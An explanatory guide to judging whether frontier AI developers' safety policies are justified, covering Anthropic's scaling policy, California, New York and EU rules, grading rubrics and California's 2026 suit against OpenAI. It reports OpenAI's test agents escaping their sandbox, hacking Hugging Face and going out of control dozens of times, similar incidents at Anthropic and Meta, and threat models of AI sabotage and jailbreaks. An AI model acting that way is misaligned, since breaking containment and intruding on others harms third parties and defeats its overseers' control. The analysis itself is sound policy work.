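# How to assess whether an AI developer's safety policy is justified

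## What it means for a safety policy to be justified

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from them. Most of these risks are catastrophic, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Companies write these policies themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

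A policy is justified when the reasons and evidence behind it are good enough for both the developer and the people exposed to the risk, given what the developer knew or could have found out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) define a framework as a corporate policy that describes a company's risk practices and justifies the claim that those practices keep risk acceptable. Without that justification, the document is only a list of promises. Justification matters all the more because, as Alaga and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, there is no common standard of acceptable risk, so each developer picks its own.

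### What a policy contains and who has one

Most policies have five working parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, shows them clearly, although Anthropic has since rewritten it.

A threat model describes how harm could occur: who acts, by what route, which missing ability the AI model would supply, and what damage follows. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must provide stronger protection. For example, Anthropic's "CBRN-3" threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison is with what those people could achieve using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

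Tests measure a model's capabilities against the threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms. Anthropic tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Crossing the CBRN-3 threshold required the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which comprise a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. The weights are numerical parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

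Decision rules set out what a developer must do in response to test results. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board. If the company could put neither the required safeguards nor an interim substitute in place, it had to withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights.

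Each part of a safety policy needs its own justification, and mistakes in one part weaken the parts that follow. If the policy sets the wrong threshold, even a careful test will measure something that doesn't matter. Similarly, a strong filter designed to stop an unlikely attack leaves the model open to the likely one.

Safety policies differ in what they include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve policies. All twelve contain deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions for halting development, and seven contain a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

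METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The practice became an industry norm that same month at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May, the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with commitments from sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu of China. According to the UK government, each company would publish a framework on how it measures risk and state when a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies, but METR's *Frontier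 AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu.

### Four questions about one rule

Whether a company has adopted a policy, whether it follows the policy, whether the policy works and whether it is justified are separate questions. One rule from Anthropic's policy shows how their answers can differ.

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones under state control. Version 2.2 of its safety policy, in force from 14 May, widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic announced its first use of ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4, on 22 May (Crouse, 2025,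 *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

Documents show whether Anthropic adopted the rule. They record a version number, an effective date, and approval by the board, which must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

Adherence is whether Anthropic follows its policy, and assessing it means comparing the company's conduct with the policy's text. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outbound network traffic, two-person authorization and control over the software on staff devices. It also concedes that the company's first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". This is Anthropic's account of itself, so an outsider would want access logs and audit results before relying on it.

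The rule is adequate if risk would stay at an acceptable level when Anthropic did everything the rule calls for. Whether it would depends on facts about thieves, employees and stolen models, some of which nobody knows. For this reason, Alaga and colleagues grade effectiveness separately from adherence, and one of their criteria, credibility, concerns the evidence behind a policy's key choices.

Judging whether the rule is justified requires examining the reasons for it, which Anthropic gave in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For the weapons threshold, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model. It said that a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, would bring that about more readily than theft would, and that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable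 of stealing the weights. The same security standard also applied at the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic said the feared scenario there is sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

This argument is specific enough to criticize. The change log gives no figure for the "relatively small number" of employees. Outside criminals often work through an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its privileged staff may also be weaker against the outsiders the rule still covers. Someone who steals the weights for commercial reasons might then let them spread. ASL-3 security also had to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and the next threshold, which was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A stolen copy of a model close to that threshold would be very useful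 to a less careful developer. The rationale looks reasonable for the weapons threshold but weak for automated research, where the company's threat model leaves out what a rival could do with the weights.

Adherence and justification can combine in any way. The table below works through the possibilities for the insider rule; its cells are hypothetical.

| | Anthropic follows the rule | Anthropic breaks the rule |
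|---|---|---|
| The rule is justified | The required controls are in place, and good evidence indicates that theft by the excluded staff would add little risk. | The evidence about the excluded staff is good, but Anthropic skips the security audits that the standard calls for. |
| The rule is not justified | The required controls are in place, but nobody has good evidence that the excluded group is small or that its thefts would matter little. | Nobody has good evidence for the exclusion, and the controls against the remaining staff are missing too. |

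Whether a developer follows its safety policy is a separate question from whether the policy is justified. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its announcement of the October 2024 revision, the company reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The lapse is evidence about the company's discipline, but not about whether the testing interval was sensible. Anthropic changed that interval in the same update, from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because, it said, the shorter one had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of better methods. An assessor can dispute that reason without knowing whether any tests ran late.

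Outsiders are most likely to miss the lower left cell, because everything they can easily check there looks good. A developer can improve its record of adherence by setting less demanding rules, since those are easier to follow.

### Motives and justifying reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration someone acts on, from a normative or justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favour of the act. Maria Alvarez's *Kinds of Reasons* (2010) discusses the distinction in full. A driver may slow down outside a school because she has spotted a police car. Her motive is to avoid a fine, but the children's safety justifies slowing down, whether or not she thought about it.

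Developers have many motives for adopting safety policies. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, a statement about its first policy, Anthropic described a dynamic in which competition between companies contributes directly to solving safety problems. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic hoped it would serve as a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators. These may be excellent reasons for having a policy, but they can't justify a developer's choice of whether the weapons threshold refers to undergraduates or to people with doctorates.

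The change to the insider rule shows why this distinction matters in practice. Anthropic narrowed the security requirement eight days before announcing that it had put ASL-3 in place, so a reader might suspect that it could not meet the older version. We can't tell from the company's published explanation whether that is true. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks and theft could be sound even if it is, just as there is still a good case for slowing down when the driver does so for fear of a fine. The argument could also fail even if the company changed the rule purely out of conviction.

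Motive can be legitimate evidence of how carefully someone has reasoned. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look less hard for objections to it, so an assessor who suspects someone reached a conclusion because it was convenient should ask for more evidence from people without that stake. Motive also matters where a policy leaves room for discretion. Version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and nobody can predict them from the text alone.

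### Accepted policies and policies that deserve acceptance

Political theory has a parallel distinction about authority. Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922), which shaped how sociologists use the word "legitimacy", treats a regime as legitimate when the people under it regard its authority as rightful. Political philosophers usually use the word to mean that an authority really has the right it claims. A tyrant whose people revere him can be legitimate in Weber's sense but not in the philosophers' sense, and people can also reject an authority that does have the right it claims.

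Safety policies have gained considerable acceptance in Weber's sense. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve published policies with a similar structure. This is weak evidence that the policies deserve acceptance, because the companies that copied the format share commercial interests with the company that started it, and copying a threshold does not make it better justified. Acceptance within the industry also comes from the wrong people, because if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used the model, worked for its developer or heard of its policy.

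In "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), A. John Simmons argues that showing a state is a good thing to have is different from showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people, which depends on its actual dealings with them. Similarly, a developer might choose an excellent limit on risk and still need to show who entitled it to choose for everyone else. The analogy is partial, because a private company does not rule the public as a state does, but it is close enough for decisions that expose strangers to serious danger without their agreement.

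### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) separates three senses in which an act can be wrong: given the facts, given what the agent believes, and given what the available evidence supports. A safety policy should be judged by the evidence, since judging it by the facts would require foresight that nobody has. If the developer's beliefs were the standard, a company could make any policy justified by declining to run tests that might reveal dangers, which is why the definition above includes the words "or could have found out".

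Frank Jackson gave the standard illustration in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. A colleague who gambled on B and happened to cure the patient would still have acted badly.

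Anthropic faced a milder version of this with Claude Opus 4. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on key tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed ASL-3 protection, but had not established that it did. The company applied the protections anyway and said it might drop them if further evaluation showed they were unnecessary. Such a finding would not have made the precaution a mistake, because the possible harm was very large and waiting for certainty would have exposed the public to that risk.

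Assessors should be particularly cautious about treating a period without incidents as evidence that a risk is low. Suppose an assessor thinks the annual chance that a developer's weights are stolen is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. A year without theft has a probability of 0.95 on the higher estimate and 0.999 on the lower. After such a year, she should put 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999), or about 49%, on the higher estimate, down from 50%. She has learned almost nothing about which estimate is right, although one is fifty times the other.

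She would learn much more from a theft, which would raise the probability that the higher estimate is correct to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%. Bad outcomes are therefore strong grounds for changing a policy, but they do not show that the original decision was unjustified, because the evidence available beforehand may have pointed firmly to the lower figure. To judge the original decision, the assessor has to examine what evidence the developer had at the time and what it chose not to look for. The developer also has to keep reassessing the policy, because a rule that was justified in May can lose its justification by September, with no change in its wording, once new evidence arrives.

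### Content, procedure and the limits of a compliance review

To justify what its safety policy contains, a developer has to give good reasons and evidence for the thresholds, tests and safeguards. It can also justify how it reached them, by showing that it heard from the right people and decided fairly. Neither justification is enough on its own, although some developers and critics treat either one as sufficient.

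John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) why a fair procedure is sometimes not enough. Any result of a lottery with fair odds is fair, because there is no other standard for a correct result. In a criminal trial, there is a fact about whether the defendant did it, and a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. Safety policies resemble trials, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how well the developer consulted people about the policy. A developer could consult biologists, security engineers, its own staff and a panel of citizens, take every objection seriously, and still adopt a weapons threshold that rests on a misleading test.

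Good evidence alone does not justify a safety policy. Experiments can indicate how much a filter lowers an attacker's chance of success, but not how much of the remaining risk the public should bear for benefits that go partly to the company and its customers. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Better measurement could help establish whether the added risk would be small, but it cannot settle whether a company is entitled to decide alone to add to an already serious danger.

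Consulting outsiders also improves a policy's content, since they know things that developers do not. Anthropic credited its choice of priority capabilities to commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research, other companies and internal discussion. These are good sources on what a model could do, but none of them has any particular authority on what the public would accept.

Version 2.2 also shows how an outside check can miss both kinds of justification. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". "Procedural" here refers to the steps the company set for itself, not to fair decision-making. A reviewer could confirm that staff had compiled the required reports, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had made their determination, and that the board had received the papers.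 The review would not cover whether the weapons threshold was set at the right level, or whether anyone outside the company should have had a say in it.

Such a review would not assess the insider rule itself. From 14 May 2025 the reviewer's benchmark was the amended text, so a security arrangement that fell short of the old standard on 13 May could meet the new one a day later without any change. The reviewer would be right to report compliance, but that finding would not be an endorsement of the policy.

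There are respectable reasons for the limit. Compliance leaves records that an auditor can check, whereas judging a policy's substance requires rare expertise and a standard that the field has not agreed on. Anthropic noted that nobody had done such a review of a responsible scaling policy before. It separately committed to seeking outside experts' input on its assessments of models and safeguards, but this is not an independent verdict on its reasoning, because Anthropic solicits the input and decides how much weight to give it.

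In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic kept the same limit on compliance reviews and set out a separate external review of the strength of its reasoning. Reviewers examine the risk report, the company's periodic account of how dangerous its models are and why it is proceeding. They consider the policy's own thresholds and decision rules only where the report relies on them. The review is mandatory only when a risk report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

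## What laws and standards require a developer to justify

Before asking a developer to justify its safety policy, an assessor should find out which reasons the law requires it to give. Laws on frontier AI can require a developer to publish a safety policy, follow it, and give reasons for thinking it adequate. California and New York require the first two. The European Union's code of practice goes further with a general duty to give reasons, but developers must give most of them to a regulator, not the public.

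| | Publish a policy | Follow it | Give reasons that it is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, with fines for a breach | No, except a published justification for each material change |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, a breach of the policy violates the Act | No test of adequacy |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, for companies that sign | Yes, to the EU's AI Office |

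### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety policy. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models it uses internally.

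The statute requires a developer only to describe its approach. A developer that writes "our executives set thresholds after reviewing the evidence" has done that. The statute does not require it to show that the executives judged well, or that a model just below the threshold is safe.

The duty to follow the framework is stricter. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general alone can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

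California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification for the modification within 30 days. Had this requirement applied in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to publish its reasons for narrowing the insider rule. But the statute sets no standard for how good a justification must be, and it doesn't require a developer to justify a threshold that it leaves unchanged.

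Developers still face some legal limits on the reasons they volunteer. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An assessor can put more trust in a published rationale if there is a penalty for lying in it, but the penalty also gives cautious developers a reason to publish fewer rationales.

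California's SB 53 requires less incident reporting than an assessor would want, since incidents are some of the best evidence of whether a policy's reasoning is sound. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must notify the state within 15 days of a critical safety incident, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that month that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling the gap a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

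### Adequacy tests that legislators gave up

Legislators in both states had earlier written a test of adequacy. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A developer could therefore have broken the law while following a weak policy perfectly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In the part of his veto message that KQED quotes, he objected that the bill's focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, so the veto was not clearly a rejection of the adequacy test. SB 53 passed a year later without the test. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry.

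New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition and brought the Act close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. If an auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, a clean report is evidence that it did, but not that the framework is adequate. The same is true of Anthropic's compliance reviews.

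Two California bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who do such checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits, and certifiers would have had to judge adequacy. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. As introduced, neither bill required developers to publish reasons for their thresholds.

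The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, so nobody can use it to demand a developer's reasons unless Congress passes it. Major AI companies have also signed a White House accord on responsible development, but it is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

### The European duty to give reasons

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. It is the closest thing in force to a legal requirement that developers justify their safety policies, and assessors anywhere can turn its provisions into questions to ask about a policy.

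A company that signs must define tiers for each major risk, based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must describe and justify how it uses those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The company must also justify when it runs extra tests during a model's life.

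When the company releases a model, the chapter also requires it to send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report explaining in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It is worth asking any developer for these conditions. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because a filter blocks questions about weapons. It should be able to say in advance what would defeat the argument, such as a jailbreak that gets past the filter on most attempts. If it can't name anything, it probably hasn't worked out what its argument depends on.

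The Code also requires each signatory to assess, at least every twelve months, whether its framework is adequate for the risks its models pose now and over the coming year. The signatory must separately assess whether it has followed the framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce these risks, so a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

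The Code's main drawback for outside assessors is limited access. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework, but the company only has to publish summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk. A journalist or an academic may know that a justification exists without being able to read it. The Code also lets the company initially decide what counts as "acceptable", though the company has to defend its decision.

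### Why a weak policy can be the safest one to write

Josephine Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that if a law punishes only the breach of a policy, a developer can avoid punishment by promising less. The RAISE Act treats a breach of the developer's own framework as a violation, so she says it rewards frameworks that minimize the chance of being found non-compliant over frameworks that minimize catastrophic risk.

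Suppose a developer is choosing between a policy with 20 specific commitments and one with 4, and each commitment has an independent 5% chance of being breached in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for the longer policy, and 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, for the shorter one. At California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the expected fines are $1 million a year for the longer policy and $200,000 for the shorter one. These amounts would be the same even if the longer policy prevented far more harm.

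Vague commitments protect a developer in the same way. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to test for dangerous capabilities "at appropriate intervals" than a promise to test "every three months".

The calculation also shows that fines alone are a weak incentive, because the difference of $800,000 is less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that California's rule covers. A large developer probably cares more about the publicity of an official finding, and how other plaintiffs could use it, than about the fine.

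The usual reply is that publication exposes weak policies. Customers, journalists, investors and legislators can see when a published framework promises little, and the embarrassment pushes the developer to improve it. Schwab's argument doesn't account for this pressure, some of which is clearly real. METR could report that three of the twelve policies it compared had no capability thresholds only because the companies had published their policies.

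There is good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses in safety policies, but much less evidence that developers then fix them. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or abandoning promises to pause development, and they did so publicly, while being graded. OpenAI did ask California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, but this was after its models had hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack seems to have prompted OpenAI to act when criticism of its published policy had not.

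The same retreat from pause promises is what we would expect if Schwab is right, but it doesn't prove her right, because competition gives developers a strong motive to drop these promises whether or not a statute punishes them for breaking them. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by comparing developers just above California's revenue threshold with those just below it, but there are so few that the results might be inconclusive. Drafting records would be better evidence, and an assessor with access to them should look for commitments that lawyers removed or softened, and for the reasons they gave.

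### Judging adequacy without an agreed standard

Schwab wants New York to require independent assessment, including of whether a developer's framework is designed to manage the risks the developer claims it addresses. She thinks this is arguably the most important kind of check and the hardest to carry out, because no authoritative standard of adequacy exists. She proposes that the legislature create the duty first and regulators then set minimum criteria.

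Critics can fairly object to assessing policies before the criteria exist. Until then, a developer can't know what would satisfy the assessor, and two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. Most of the people best placed to draft the criteria also work for developers, so the first official standard could easily describe what the industry already does.

Courts have long judged whether precautions are adequate without a written standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court considered two tugboats whose barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution that is cheap and available. By the same reasoning, an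 assessor who finds that every AI developer omits some safeguard still has to ask whether omitting it is reasonable. The comparison is weaker on timing, because the court ruled after the barges had sunk, whereas an assessor is supposed to judge a safety policy before any harm occurs.

Risk management standards rarely set a maximum level of risk, but they do describe what an organization should be able to explain about its own limits. ISO 31000, the general international guideline on managing risk, calls these limits "risk criteria". It advises an organization to specify how much risk it may take and of what kind, and to take account of its obligations and the views of the people affected. ISO 31000 is voluntary, but SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework, so an assessor in California has a reason to ask about ISO 31000.

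*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, compares standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the memo, an organization setting its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 23894 should consider, among other things, how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, determine the level of risk, keep measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together or in sequence.

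An assessor can apply these points to Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. She would ask how many people a successful attack might kill, how many people with an undergraduate science degree might attempt one, and how much a model at the threshold would raise their chance of success. On consistency, she would ask why version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the same security standard for CBRN-3, which concerns weapons, as for AI R&D-4, which concerns automated research. Using the same standard would make sense if theft of either model were about equally dangerous, and she should ask Anthropic for the estimates behind it. On combinations, she would ask what happens when one model crosses both thresholds.

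The Oxford comparison found that the companies rarely answer questions like these in their policies. They tended not to justify their choice of thresholds explicitly, and they rarely explained how uncertainty affected that choice. They often didn't connect a threshold to likelihood or severity, so a reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI's "high" level means the same amount of risk for biological weapons as for cyberattacks. They also relied heavily on tests of what models can do, without explaining how a test score translates into a chance of real harm.

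Ziosi and colleagues considered Anthropic one of the most explicit of the five because it explained that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on US biosafety levels, the government's rules for handling dangerous organisms. This analogy gives a reason for having levels with increasingly strict precautions, but it doesn't explain where any particular level should be set. Assessors will often find rationales like this, which support the form of a rule but not its content.

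Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. An assessor can ask where that number came from, whether passengers would accept it, and whether an aircraft meets it. It is hard to ask the same questions about a threshold described only as "significant help".

Standards also have weaknesses. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are normally the organization's. A company could follow the guideline carefully and still treat a danger to strangers mainly as a danger to its reputation. The medical device standard ISO 14971 is a better model because it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that the standards are often abstract, that they weren't written with frontier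 AI in mind, and that ISO reviews its standards only every five years. An assessor can use the standards to decide which reasons to ask for, but not to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorization. The case could lead a court to examine OpenAI's safety practices directly, even without a law that requires the company to justify them.

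The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. That omission alone doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws.

California challenges both OpenAI's adherence to its own policies and the adequacy of its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The passage doesn't name the Preparedness Framework and could cover any internal rule on testing. On adequacy, the state alleges that OpenAI kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, deliberately left out or removed protections during training and testing, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging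 Face. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as strictly controlled and constantly monitored.

In the adequacy claim, California judges OpenAI by the evidence available before the attack, regardless of what the company promised. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what OpenAI knew about its models and its testing environment. The nuisance claim goes further. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state contends that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than its benefits to society can justify. A judge ruling on that argument would weigh the risk itself, and a vague policy would be no defence. Such general law therefore reduces the incentive to write weak policies. The claim about misleading statements partly restores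 that incentive, because a company that says little about its safeguards makes fewer statements that could mislead.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That may be a good argument about fairness between companies, but like the tug owners' argument about radios, it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

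The money at stake is hard to estimate. California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can instead count violations by the number of people a business misled, which could produce a far larger sum. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

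The documents that emerge from California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be more useful to an assessor than the penalties. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says, according to NPR, that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could also reveal internal arguments about why OpenAI considered its test environment secure enough, which no American AI statute requires it to publish. A settlement before trial could keep much of that material private.

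A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued over the same attack in September under the Unfair Competition Law and a state anti-hacking statute. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group doesn't claim to have been hacked. This could be a serious obstacle to its Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property.

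No court has yet ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. In his newsletter of 22 November, Attorney General Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" but announced no further step in the case (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*).

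## Scoring a policy against published criteria

A sensible first step in assessing a safety policy is to grade it on each item in a published list of criteria. The assessor doesn't need the developer's cooperation, and anyone who doubts a grade can check it against the policy. By the end, the assessor should know which choices the developer has explained, which it has announced without explanation, and where other companies have promised more.

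A grader can see that a developer gives a reason for a threshold but can't judge whether the reason is sound, because that depends on facts about models and attackers that a policy rarely contains. Developers also leave some of their reasons out of public documents, including many of the reasons they send to the EU's AI Office. A low score for reasons therefore means only that the developer hasn't publicly explained its choices.

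### A rubric with seven criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, groups seven criteria into three categories. Effectiveness means adequacy, adherence is how likely the developer is to follow the policy, and assurance is how well outsiders can confirm both. The rubric lists 21 indicators under the criteria so that graders know what to look for.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
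|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments, developer's competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Staff's access to resources, staff's autonomy |
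| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders give the policy a letter grade on each criterion, from A (the gold standard) to F. The grade reflects how fully the policy satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the developer's effort is proportionate to the stakes.

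Credibility is the criterion that bears most directly on whether a policy is justified. The grader looks first for a causal pathway from each part of the policy to lower risk, then for evidence that the pathway works, and then for agreement among experts. Alaga and colleagues count expert agreement as weaker than experimental evidence because experts may be biased. They also separate credibility from industry practice, since the ideal policy might be to train no frontier model until somebody can formally verify that it is safe, even if no company does this. The court in the tugboat case reasoned similarly that carrying radios could be a necessary precaution even if it was not standard practice.

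Robustness concerns what happens if the developer is wrong. Applying safeguards well before a model reaches a threshold gives a company some protection if its tests underestimate the model, but a company that relies on a single filter has no protection if that filter fails. Protection takes time and money, and graders can decide under the rubric that some of it isn't worth having.

The other two indicators that matter for justification are in the assurance category. "Rationales" covers whether the developer explains its main choices, and "expert review" covers whether independent experts examine the policy's effectiveness. Feasibility, compliance, empowerment and implementation audits are about adherence to the policy.

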